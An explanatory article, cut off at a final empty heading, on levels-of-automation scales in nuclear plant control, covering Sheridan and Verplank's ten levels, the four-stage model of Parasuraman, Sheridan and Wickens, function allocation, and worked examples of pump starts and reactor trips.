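# Levels of automation in nuclear plant control

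## Why reactor designers needed steps between manual and automatic control

In nuclear plant control, a level of automation is a named step on a scale from manual to fully automatic performance of a task. Engineers and regulators use these scales to state what the operator does and what the computer does. For example, an operator may open a valve, a computer may open it after an operator agrees, or a computer may open it and report afterwards. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. US nuclear safety reviewers use five.

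A nuclear plant uses the heat of fission to make steam for a turbine. A small crew runs it from a control room, out of sight of most of the machinery, reading thousands of instruments and using thousands of controls to operate equipment such as valves and pumps remotely. The earliest plants used very little automation because the technology was limited and the reactors were prototypes. Automation then grew unevenly. In the early 1980s, Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, contrasted the US Navy, which seemed to depend heavily on its crews, with the designers of Canada's CANDU power reactors, who had chosen highly automatic, computer-driven control.

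### What operators do, and what machines do beside them

If the water level in a steam generator begins to fall, an operator has to notice it, work out why, decide on a response and carry it out. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, call these activities monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. They wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and added a fifth activity, interface management, which covers finding the right display on the screens.

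Machines can take over part of the work of detection, diagnosis, planning and action. An alarm system detects some problems, and a computerised support system can help diagnose them. Operators usually plan from written procedures. A computer-based procedure displays these on a screen and may also read plant data, evaluate the steps or carry them out. Control software can then send a series of commands to the equipment. Operators still do a good deal of monitoring, even in a highly automated plant. Kisner and colleagues cited a study of 381 US reactor operators in which monitoring took up to 36 per cent of their time.

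Most plant automation is older and simpler than a computer-based procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* lists five kinds of automatic device in a simulated plant at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. The table defines each kind and gives a typical example.

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action in a safety-critical situation | Keeps the valve to a low-pressure cooling system shut while the reactor coolant is at high pressure |
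| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as power, temperature or pressure | Holds the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure, at a chosen value |
| Limitation | Keeps an operating value within a preset bound | Lowers reactor power as it nears its operating ceiling |
| Protection | Keeps a safety-critical value within a preset bound | Scrams the reactor: drives in the control rods and stops the chain reaction |
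| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a preset order | Starts a pump's oil supply, then the pump, then opens the outlet valve |

These devices leave people with very different amounts to do. Someone has to choose the value a controller holds, while a scram needs no human action at the moment it happens. An interlock only restricts the operator, but its designer still has to decide whether the operator can override it. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) advise that an interlock should not start a blocked action by itself once the blocking condition clears; the operator should have to give the command again. They also warn against interlocks that operators cannot override, because a normally undesirable action is sometimes the only one that will solve the problem.

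The degree of automation varies within a plant. Kisner and colleagues noted that the block valves for maintenance were purely manual, while the steam generators in the same plant had sophisticated control with several modes. Any useful statement about automation therefore has to refer to a particular system or task.

### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both. The classic aid is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1951 in work on air traffic control, reproduced in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). According to Fitts, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and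 exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

Fitts's comparison of human and machine abilities is partly out of date. Dickerson and colleagues at the NRC point out that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once looked uniquely human. A more serious problem is that two columns of abilities give a designer no procedure for dividing up the functions of a complex plant, and engineers in the decades after Fitts mostly worked without one. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) recalled an earlier study of military procurement, where regulations required function allocation as a design step. That study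 found no case in the literature of anyone doing this in an orderly way across a whole system. Pulliam and colleagues observed that designers working from habit tended to automate whatever was easy to automate, including tasks that people did better, and to leave the most burdensome tasks to the operators.

The NRC sponsored their method as a remedy, and *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation* counts it among the earliest guides of its kind for nuclear plants and a foundation for later standards. A design team first identifies the functions that must go to a machine, because a regulation requires it, the surroundings would harm a person or the response has to come faster than a person can react. It then identifies those that must go to people, such as devising a strategy or judging what an event means. The team makes its best guess at whether to assign each remaining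 function, normally a substantial part of the plant, to a person, a machine or some combination. It then checks whether people can do what the design asks of them and whether an operator would accept the resulting job. If either check fails, the team repeats the process. Each round may involve several hundred separate decisions, most of which rest on expert judgment.

Pulliam and colleagues also rejected an assumption behind the either-or choice, that machines do well whatever people do badly. They wrote that people and machines are both very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and that neither is well suited to weighing many values against one another. So they rated each function once for human performance and once for machine performance, and plotted it as a point on a plane. If both perform badly, the function needs a redesign. If only one is acceptable, the function goes to that one.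 Near the diagonal, where the two are about equally good, the choice can depend on cost, the workers' preferences or experience with a proven design. Experts can use the diagram to organise an argument, but it cannot settle one. Its axes have no numbers because Pulliam and colleagues thought both kinds of performance were hard to measure.

A two-way choice between manual and automatic fails most plainly when a person and a machine share a task, because it doesn't specify how they share it. For example, one version of a computer-based procedure only displays the text. Another reads the plant data and marks which conditions the plant meets. A third recommends the next action, and a fourth carries out a series of steps, then stops until the operator tells it to continue. O'Hara and colleagues describe a system of this last kind that also lets operators choose to control each transition between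 steps themselves. A designer who can specify only "manual" or "automatic" cannot distinguish these versions, though they give the crew quite different jobs.

Operators still have duties when a function is fully automated. The NRC's 2012 review model for human factors engineering, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who use it, gives the example of an action that must follow within seconds of a pump trip (a sudden shutdown). Operators would probably not recognise the trip and respond in time, so the action should probably be automatic. But applicants must also consider the crew's duty to monitor automatic functions, detect their failures and take manual control when necessary. Responsibilities deliberately overlap as a safeguard.

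New reactor designs fit the two columns of Fitts's list even less well, because the list has no column for functions that physical processes perform. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, without any device or person intervening. Others cool themselves by natural circulation when the pumps stop. According to Dickerson and colleagues, the draft rule for advanced reactors that the NRC introduced in October 2024 would have applicants allocate safety functions among active systems, passive features and inherent characteristics, as well as people.

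### The operator as supervisor

Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a person directs a machine that does the immediate work. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan's chapter on remote manipulation in space, describes a supervisor who gives a computer its goals, constraints, plans and orders. The computer does the task with its own sensing and intelligence, reports progress and difficulties, and provides raw sensor data on request. Sheridan called it "simplistic" to pose the problem as humans versus robots, and thought research should examine how the two cooperate.

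The simplest reactor example is a device that holds a quantity at a set point. An operator picks the value, and the device makes continual small corrections. Kisner and colleagues compared the operator of a highly automated plant to an outer control loop around the machine's inner loops. They described an operator who monitors, plans and solves problems, and who intervenes less often the higher the job sits in the hierarchy.

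Designers judge an operator's job partly by its workload, which is the mental and physical effort the tasks demand and also depends on how much the tasks overlap. Automation removes tedious work, but it can also add work because someone has to configure, monitor and redirect it. A very light workload is also a problem. Under the NRC's review model, preventing boredom is an acceptable reason to leave a function with people.

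Another measure is situation awareness, an operator's grasp of the plant's present state and where it is heading. Pulliam and colleagues explained how automation might weaken it. An operator who decides each control action has to keep an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Once a machine takes over part of the sequence, the operator only monitors, and people monitor badly. Their attention lags, they learn more slowly, and they are less effective in an emergency. The resulting difficulty in noticing a fault or taking over from automation is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

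Their example starts with a small leak of reactor coolant. The controller that holds the pressurizer level replaces the lost water from the reserves, so the level stays normal and the operator may notice nothing. When an alarm finally sounds, the operator first calls for more water from the reserves, which are already empty. The controller has worked correctly, but this has hidden the leak during the time when the crew could have acted. O'Hara and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an automatic pump keeps a leaking tank full. They add that when the level finally drops, the crew must quickly work out whether the automation or the tank has failed.

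Pulliam and colleagues held that a design should give the operator better displays and also require the operator to do something with the information. That is an argument for stopping short of full automation even where it would work, because having to approve a step gives the operator an occasion to look at it, although operators may not do so. The steps between manual and automatic control therefore gave designers words for tasks that people and machines share, and a way to choose deliberately how much of a task to leave to people.

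### Four uses of a scale

Kisner and colleagues remarked that the value of a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting things into named classes, depends on what people can do with the results. People have tried to use levels of automation for four purposes, and a scale may serve one well and another badly.

The most modest use of a scale of automation levels is to describe a system that already exists or is being designed. For this purpose, a scale works if two engineers looking at the same equipment give it the same label, and if a colleague can learn something useful from that label. The label doesn't have to cover everything about the system. O'Hara and colleagues treated level as one of six dimensions of automation, along with the kind of work it does, its internal processing, its operating modes, how flexibly tasks can move between person and machine, and its reliability.

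To specify a design, an engineer has to choose a level of automation and defend the choice. In its review model, the NRC expects applicants to do this for each function, with technical reasons. Functions that need a very fast response, constant repetition or great precision are better suited to machines, while those that need human knowledge and judgment are better suited to people. These considerations narrow the choice but do not settle it, and in 2010 O'Hara and colleagues found that designers had no method for deciding which combination of level, function and flexibility suited a given application. Later work has not supplied one for reactors. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources, of which 112 discussed level-of-automation frameworks, but 39 per cent of the 123 offered purely qualitative approaches and only about a quarter were quantitative. They saw no clear fit between the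 qualitative frameworks and plants that divide critical safety functions among people, machines and passive features.

Safety reviewers use levels to organise their questions. If a system waits for approval, they ask what the operator sees before approving. If it acts alone except in certain cases, they ask how the operator learns that such a case has arisen. O'Hara and Fleger therefore give separate guidance for automation that shares a task, automation that acts by consent and automation that acts by exception. A scale can be useful to reviewers even if it can't be used to predict anything about the crew, provided it helps them ask the right questions.

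The most ambitious use of levels of automation is to predict how well a crew will perform. A designer might predict, for example, that a higher level will improve routine work but worsen the handling of failures. Such predictions assume that the level of automation affects performance, which only experiments with operators can show. After reanalysing four simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the technical basis for these predictions in complex workplaces was weaker than they had expected, and that relying on them could lead designers to build unsafe systems.

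## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The ten-level scale came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank, of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed research on controlling undersea vehicles remotely, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance, much as a reactor operator works pumps and valves from the control room.

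Divers were then reaching the limits of the depths at which they could work, and no robot could replace them. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought that engineers lacked both the devices and the understanding to build one. They proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. The laboratory was working on an intermediate system in which an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn and pull. If the arm met strong resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the turn.

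### The 1978 table and the list of 2000

Most later work relies on a short version of the scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, its levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
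4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts automatically and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only if it decides to.
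10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The 1978 table was much more detailed than the list of 2000, which has no column for what the human does. It ran to three pages, with one column for the human's actions and another for the computer's, and arrows showing which steps depended on which. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that Sheridan and Verplank built their levels by assigning five functions to either the operator or the computer: "gets" (the options), "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". Johnson and colleagues list a sixth function, requesting options, which only the human could perform, and note that only the computer could perform "tells". They infer that the human was supposed to initiate the activity and had an unstated duty to monitor it.

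Some of the levels also changed their meaning. A slide from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, paraphrases the early levels of the 1978 scale. At level 3 the computer offers options and suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not perform. In the 2000 list, the computer offers a shortlist with no recommendation at level 3 and first makes a suggestion at level 4. An engineer who describes an advisory system as "level 3" therefore has to specify which version of the scale they mean.

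The change at level 6 matters more for safety. Johnson and colleagues reproduce the 1978 wording, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In 2000 this became a "restricted time to veto". A five-second countdown on a control-room screen satisfies the later wording, but it satisfies the earlier one only if an operator can read the message, check the plant and reach the stop button in that time.

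### Starting a pump at each level

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot reactor coolant flows through tubes in a tall vessel called the steam generator and boils a separate supply of water. Feedwater pumps replace the water that leaves as steam. Suppose one of these pumps weakens and the water level begins to fall. The crew could start a standby pump, open the feedwater valve wider, reduce the reactor's power so that less water boils away, or trip the reactor by hand. Starting the standby pump is the best response, and the table shows who does what at each level of the 2000 list. The list does not specify who acts at levels 2 to 4, but the table assigns the action to the operator because the computer first carries out an action at level 5.

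| Level | Who lists the options | Who chooses | Who permits the start | Who starts the pump | Who reports the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | No report needed |
| 2 | Computer: all four | Operator | Operator | Operator | No report needed |
| 3 | Computer: perhaps two | Operator | Operator | Operator | No report needed |
| 4 | Computer: only the pump | Computer suggests, operator decides | Operator | Operator | No report needed |
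| 5 | Computer: only the pump | Computer | Operator, who must approve | Computer | Not specified |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Nobody, but the operator can veto | Computer | Computer gives notice beforehand; afterwards not specified |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, if the operator asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, if it decides to |
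| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Nobody has to |

From level 2 to level 4, only the set of options on the screen changes. The operator still chooses an action and carries it out, but a shorter set can influence the choice. Suppose that at level 3 the computer offers two options, starting the standby pump or opening the feedwater valve further. The operator knows that the pump has a damaged bearing and that the valve is already almost fully open. Reducing power is the sensible response, but it isn't on the screen. An operator who relies on the display may not think of it, though an experienced one will.

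At level 5 the computer, rather than the operator, starts the pump, but only if the operator approves. At level 6 the computer starts the pump unless the operator prevents it. The two levels differ most when the operator is busy with another alarm and does not respond. In that case, the pump stays off at level 5 and the water keeps falling, while at level 6 the pump starts.

Slides from the University of Tsukuba on automated driving divide the whole scale by who has the final say, with the human at one end and the machine at the other. This is a natural reading of the step from approval to veto, but it doesn't explain why levels 7 to 10 are separate, since the machine has the final say at all four.

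From level 7 upwards, the levels differ almost entirely in what the computer reports to the operator. The same pump starts at the same moment at levels 7, 8 and 9, but the difference in reporting may be serious in the control room. At level 8, the computer reports an action only if asked, and an operator who does not suspect that the pump has started has no reason to ask. That operator may see the water still low, open the feedwater valve as well, and overfill the steam generator. Level 10 does not fit this pattern neatly, because in the 2000 wording the computer also decides "everything", which goes beyond reporting.

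Real equipment does not always fit even this part of the scale, and two competent engineers could assign the same control panel different levels. For example, a lamp on the panel might light whenever the standby pump runs, with no alarm. The lamp always shows that the pump is running, which suggests level 7. But the operator finds out only by looking, and looking at one lamp among thousands is close to asking, which suggests level 8.

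The scale also leaves out some ordinary designs. On a modern control screen, an operator might pick "start standby pump" from a menu, after which a program runs the start-up sequence. The computer lists the options, the operator chooses and the computer acts. The descriptions of levels 2 and 3 do not mention the computer acting, and level 5 requires the computer to have made a suggestion. Many other combinations are possible. Either the operator or the computer can do each of three tasks (listing the options, choosing one and starting the pump), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. With three rules for permission (approval, veto or neither) and four for reporting (always, on request, at the computer's discretion or never), the total is 8 × 3 × 4 = 96. Many of these make no sense, such as a rule that operators must approve their own actions, but a good number of workable designs remain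 beyond the ten levels. According to Johnson and colleagues, a footnote to Sheridan and Verplank's original table mentioned other possible variations.

Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 depends on the human being able to stop the action, but "stop" is not among the functions from which Sheridan and Verplank assembled the levels. They suggest that this may be because the table sets out the work as a sequence, when in practice the human has to watch and assess while the computer proceeds.

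### What the numbers permit

The numbers from 1 to 10 form at most an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distances between them. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the runner in second place beat the runner in fourth, but not by how many seconds.

With an ordinal scale, any relabelling that preserves the order is as good as the original. Squaring every level, for example, gives a scale of 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, without changing the order or any equipment. But level 4 becomes 16 and level 8 becomes 64, so the ratio between them rises from two to four. The claim that level 8 is twice level 4 therefore depends on the choice of labels and doesn't describe the pump. Differences also depend on the labels, since the steps from 4 to 5 and from 7 to 8 look equal but become 9 and 15 after squaring.

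Averaging the levels is a more tempting mistake, because a manager may want one figure for a whole plant. If one plant has functions at levels 2 and 8 and another has functions at levels 5 and 6, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so the second plant looks more automated. Squaring the labels keeps the levels in the same order, but the averages become 34 and 30.5, which reverses the ranking. A statement such as "more than half of the functions are at level 5 or above" is safe, because it uses only the order of the levels.

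This assumes that the ordering of the levels is sound, which Johnson and colleagues dispute. They ask whether a computer that gets the options really has less autonomy than one that selects among them, if the first computer can filter the options and the human has no other way to learn what they are. They also ask whether starting an action involves more autonomy than telling someone about it, and say this probably depends on what the machine starts and what it has to report.

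The pump example suggests that the order of the levels is easy to defend only within each group. A full set of options leaves the operator more to work with than a shortlist, and a duty to report always is stricter than a duty to report on request. Between groups, the order is closer to a convention. One computer might announce the pump start in advance but report the result only on request, while another starts the pump unannounced and always reports the result. The first gives the operator a chance to intervene, while the second ensures that the operator knows what happened. Johnson and colleagues used a combination like the first in their own analysis. They added the reporting rule of level 8 to level 6 and still called it level 6.

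Endsley and Kaber's later scale, also of ten levels, has a similar difficulty. Each level assigns four functions to the human, the computer or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At level 6 the human and the computer share the generating and selecting. At level 7 only the computer generates options, and only the human selects one. Whether level 7 is more automated than level 6 therefore depends on how much each function matters in the task.

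### An automatic reactor trip

If the standby pump does not start and the water level keeps falling, the plant's protection system will trip, or scram, the reactor. Several separate instrument channels each measure the water level in the steam generator and compare it with a fixed limit. When enough channels read below that limit, commonly two out of four, the system releases the control rods without anyone's approval, and an alarm announces the trip.

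The protection system is at level 7 in the 2000 wording of the scale, because it acts automatically and then necessarily informs the human. It therefore ranks above every system that gives advice or waits for approval. Yet its logic is little more than a comparison and a vote. It does not generate options or choose among them, because engineers chose both the limit and the response when they designed the plant.

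A diagnostic program might read hundreds of measurements, infer that the feedwater pump is losing output, and recommend starting the standby pump. If the operator decides whether to follow the advice, the program is at level 4, which is lower than the trip logic's level even though the program can do far more. People who call equipment "highly automated" can easily confuse its authority, which is what it may do without permission, with its capability, which is what it can work out or carry out. From level 5 upwards, the scale is mostly about authority and reporting.

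Johnson and colleagues draw a related distinction between two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (operating without outside help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). The trip logic is entirely self-sufficient at its one task, but Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Its self-directedness is harder to judge, because the trip needs no consent when it happens, but people set the rule in advance and the machine cannot depart from it.

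Designers give this simple device so much authority because a delayed or missed trip can damage the fuel, whereas an unnecessary one loses electricity and disturbs the plant. Engineers can also test a comparison with a fixed limit far more thoroughly than a program that interprets hundreds of readings. A system's level therefore does not measure its sophistication, and the most advanced software is not necessarily the best suited to act alone.

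The scale also doesn't account for how easily the operator can undo an action. An operator who sees that the standby pump has started needlessly can normally switch it off, but a trip runs to completion, and bringing the reactor back to power may take many hours. If the computer reports both actions automatically, both are at level 7.

### What Sheridan said about its purpose

The table's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Starting a pump is roughly one such step, but dealing with the falling water level takes more, since the crew must also notice the fall, find the cause, check that the standby pump is fit to run and confirm that water is flowing. Even level 10 meant full autonomy only for the one step. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers later extended the levels to all the activity of complex teams of people and machines. They think this may explain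 Sheridan's remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

In 2018 Sheridan wrote more explicitly that levels of automation were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*). He gave the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. On this account, the scale laid out the possible designs, and choosing among them required other evidence.

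Readers who took the scale for a design guide nevertheless had some reason to. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues, with Sheridan as second author, presented their model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", and to what extent. That is close to a prescription, although the model contained more than the ten levels. Sheridan's 2018 statement is therefore good evidence of how he came to see the scale, but it does not fully describe what the field had been offered.

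The levels are also misread as a measure of how well a machine performs. Michael Rayo, in the forum post *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, argues that a level describes at most the upper limit of what a machine can do. In Rayo's view, most AI developers have come to treat it as a goal and as a reliable description of performance, an idea Rayo does not find in the early reports. A computer that starts a pump and always reports having done so is at level 7 even if it was the wrong pump.

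Parasuraman and colleagues addressed one of the weaknesses that the pump example shows. They kept the ten levels but rated a system separately on acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so it could be at a high level for one and a low level for another.

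## The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Most of the ten levels describe how a computer proposes or takes an action, so they are of little use for describing equipment that only gathers or interprets data, as much of the equipment in a control room does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore sorted the work that automation can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Engineers usually call these the stages of automation, because they follow the order in which a person might take in a situation and respond to it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

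### The work in each stage

Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. At a low level of automation, a machine might only collect and display readings. At a higher level, it might highlight the readings it ranks as most important, and at a still higher level, it might hide the rest. Hiding is riskier than highlighting when the machine ranks the readings wrongly, because an operator can still find a displayed reading that isn't highlighted.

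Information analysis means interpreting the data. A simple program might extend a trend and warn the crew that, at the present rate, the water level in a steam generator will reach its lower limit in four minutes. A more advanced one might combine many readings to infer that a feedwater pump is failing.

Decision and action selection means choosing what to do. The ten-level list fits this stage best. Unlike diagnosis, this stage requires a program to have a rule for weighing one possible mistake against another.

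Suppose a program estimates a 5 per cent chance that the reactor needs a trip. Let p be that chance, M the loss from missing a necessary trip and U the loss from an unnecessary one. Tripping has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, or equivalently when p is greater than U / (U + M). If the designers judged a missed trip to be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold is 1 per cent and the program recommends a trip. At 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent and the program recommends waiting. An operator can therefore accept the program's diagnosis, which is the same in both cases, and still have good reason to reject its recommendation.

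Action implementation means carrying out the choice, and its level of automation depends on how much of the manual work the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues used the example of a photocopier, with which a person may sort and staple the pages by hand or have the machine do both. In a control room, an operator might work each valve and pump separately or press one button that starts a sequence.

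### Profiles of control-room systems

Rating a system separately at each stage produces a profile of four levels, which can differ. The table gives profiles for four systems that might help a crew when the water level in a steam generator falls. It uses three coarse settings. "None" means the crew does the work, "low" means the machine helps and the crew finishes it, and "high" means the machine does the work without needing the crew.

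| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying out the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | High: reads the level continuously and alerts the crew | Low: compares the level with a limit, and the crew finds the cause | None | None |
| Computer-based procedure that recommends a step | High: reads the values that each step needs | Low: checks the conditions for each step, and the crew judges whether the procedure suits the event | Low: recommends the next step | None |
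| Automatic protection system | High: reads several separate channels | High: compares each channel with the limit and counts the votes | High: trips the reactor without approval | High: releases the control rods |
| Start-up program for the standby pump | None | None | None | High: starts the oil supply, then the pump, then opens the valve |

The alarm system and the start-up program have the same highest level, but describing both as "highly automated" would hide the differences in the crew's work and in the effects of a failure. The two systems leave the crew with almost opposite jobs. With the alarm system, the crew learns that the water is falling and has to do nearly everything else. With the start-up program, the crew has to notice the fall, explain it and choose the pump, and then the program does the rest. If the alarm fails, the crew may not know that anything is wrong, whereas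 if the program fails, the crew already wants the pump to run and has a reason to check whether it has started.

A profile can also describe a design that the ten-level scale leaves out, in which an operator picks the pump from a menu and a program starts it. The decision stage is at "none" and the action stage is at "high". The profile can change during operation. For example, if the crew switches off the recommendations in a computer-based procedure, the decision stage drops to "none" while the software keeps reading the plant data.

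The ratings still depend on what an engineer means by a level. The table rates the protection system's analysis as high because no person takes part in it, although the calculation is very simple. But Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated higher levels of analysis with more demanding work, such as combining several variables into one. By that standard, the protection system's analysis is low. Engineers can therefore confuse authority with capability in a profile, as they can with the ten levels, so they need to agree on a standard before comparing ratings.

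### From a profile to a design

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model for choosing designs as well as describing them. A design team first asks which of the four stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. It then checks the effects on users, considers reliability and the consequences of mistakes, and revises the levels as often as necessary.

Suppose a team wants software to deal with a falling water level, and its first proposal is for the software to read the instruments, diagnose the cause, choose a response and carry it out. The team has to ask what this would do to the crew, which Parasuraman and colleagues made the primary test of a design. They discussed four effects in particular:

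- **Workload.** Automation can raise it as well as lower it.
- **Situation awareness.** People are less likely to notice a change in the plant when someone or something else has made it.
- **Complacency.** Operators may stop checking a system that is usually right, especially when they have other tasks to attend to.
- **Skill.** Operators who rarely choose a response themselves become worse at choosing one.

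In a simulator trial, the team might find that crews have less to do but are slow to notice when the software starts the wrong pump. It could then lower the level of automation at the decision stage, so that the software only recommends an action, and leave the acquisition and analysis stages unchanged. The new version needs its own trial, because judging a recommendation takes time and a crew in an emergency may have little. If the workload is too high, the team has to adjust the levels again.

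These trials have to include failures of the software itself, which are easy to confuse with failures of the plant. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discussed a relevant experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It compared a manual version of a procedure for testing a plant's pressure relief system with computer-based versions at three degrees of automation. A relief valve that fails to close is a plant fault, which good software may help the crew handle. The automation fails when the procedure suddenly becomes unavailable, suggests a wrong step or does not report a critical state of the relief system. Testing only the stuck valve reveals little about complacency, because the crew can rely on the software throughout without harm.

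Once the effects on the crew look acceptable, the team considers what Parasuraman and colleagues called secondary criteria, mainly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The team may choose a different level because of either one. It can't fully separate these criteria from the effects on the crew. Operators are most likely to stop checking a system that has worked for months, so making the software more reliable may also make its rare failures harder to catch.

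The US aviation regulator, the FAA, used stricter wording in its 2003 design standard for automation, which cites the 2000 paper. Under the standard, designers may automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or the person's own performance of the task. Taken literally, that would rule out many high levels of automation, since taking over someone's work normally reduces their involvement. The four-stage procedure, however, lets a team accept some loss of involvement in return for a lower workload or a faster response. The FAA's testing rules are more compatible with the procedure. They require designers to test automation in normal and failure modes, with representative users in a realistic setting, before anyone relies on it.

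The procedure has no rule for weighing one effect against another. If a higher level reduces workload by a third but makes crews slower to notice faults, the team still has to decide whether the change is worthwhile. This weakens the 2000 paper's claim to offer an objective basis for choosing what to automate. Sheridan later doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". The four-stage procedure fits that view if designers use it to organise the trial and error.

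In the early 2000s, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel also criticised the measures themselves, arguing that situation awareness, workload and trust in automation were "folk models", familiar ideas without a strong scientific basis. If they were right, a design team would have no sound way to carry out the primary test. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers could measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that many experiments supported the concepts. This is a good answer to the charge that the ideas can't be measured, but a team still has to choose among the measures, and two measures of situation awareness may disagree about the same crew.

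### High-risk decisions

Parasuraman and colleagues defined the risk of a decision as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. In their worked example, future air traffic control, they recommended high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis, if the automation proved reliable. They considered high levels of decision automation suitable for low-risk decisions. For other decisions, they advised that the computer should at most suggest an action and leave a person to carry it out. If designers did automate further in a risky setting, they should leave the person some part in the action, as a last chance to catch a mistake.

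They allowed exceptions to this limit. High levels of automation could be justified for a risky decision if nobody would have to step in when the automation failed, or if a person could not respond in time. One of their examples of the time condition was a reactor whose control rods drop into the core without human intervention. The first condition is much harder to meet in a nuclear plant, where the crew has to back up the automatic functions, so the case for an automatic trip rests mainly on time. In its standard, the FAA similarly advises against automation that can veto a user's actions, unless the user would not have enough time to decide.

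This advice is hard to apply to level 5 of the older scale, at which the computer acts once the operator approves. The computer does more than suggest an action, because it also carries it out. But in a four-stage profile, the operator still makes the decision, and only the action stage is highly automated. Whether a designer should reject such a system for risky work depends on whether the operator uses real judgment when approving, which can't be determined from the level or the profile.

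### Combining stages and levels into a degree of automation

To compare designs in a single ranking, researchers combine stages and levels into a degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it automates a stage at a higher level, automates a later stage, or combines higher levels with more automated stages. By these rules, the degree of automation rises from the alarm system in the table to the computer-based procedure to the protection system, because each step raises the level of at least one stage and lowers none.

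The rules fail when one system has the higher level in an early stage and the other in a later one. For example, a diagnostic program might read the instruments and identify the failing feedwater pump but recommend nothing. Its profile is high, high, none, none. The profile of the computer-based procedure in the table is high, low, low, none. The diagnostic program automates more of the analysis and the procedure automates more of the decision-making, so neither has the higher degree of automation.

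Scoring the levels and adding them up doesn't solve the problem. If "low" counts as 1 and "high" as 2, both systems score 4. If "high" counts as 3, the diagnostic program scores higher, 6 to 5. If "high" counts as 2 but the decision stage is given double weight, the procedure scores higher, 5 to 4. The model provides no basis for choosing among these scorings, because its levels, like the older ten, are only ordinal, and nobody has established the relative importance of the stages.

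Four stages with three settings each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles, and therefore 3,240 pairs of different profiles. In 2,025 of those pairs, or 62.5 per cent, each profile is higher than the other in at least one stage. The rule that a later stage counts as more automation settles some of these conflicts. Real designs are also easier to rank than this count suggests, because designers who automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. Still, the degree of automation does not help a designer choose between a better diagnosis and a recommended step.

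### Whether the stages can be separated

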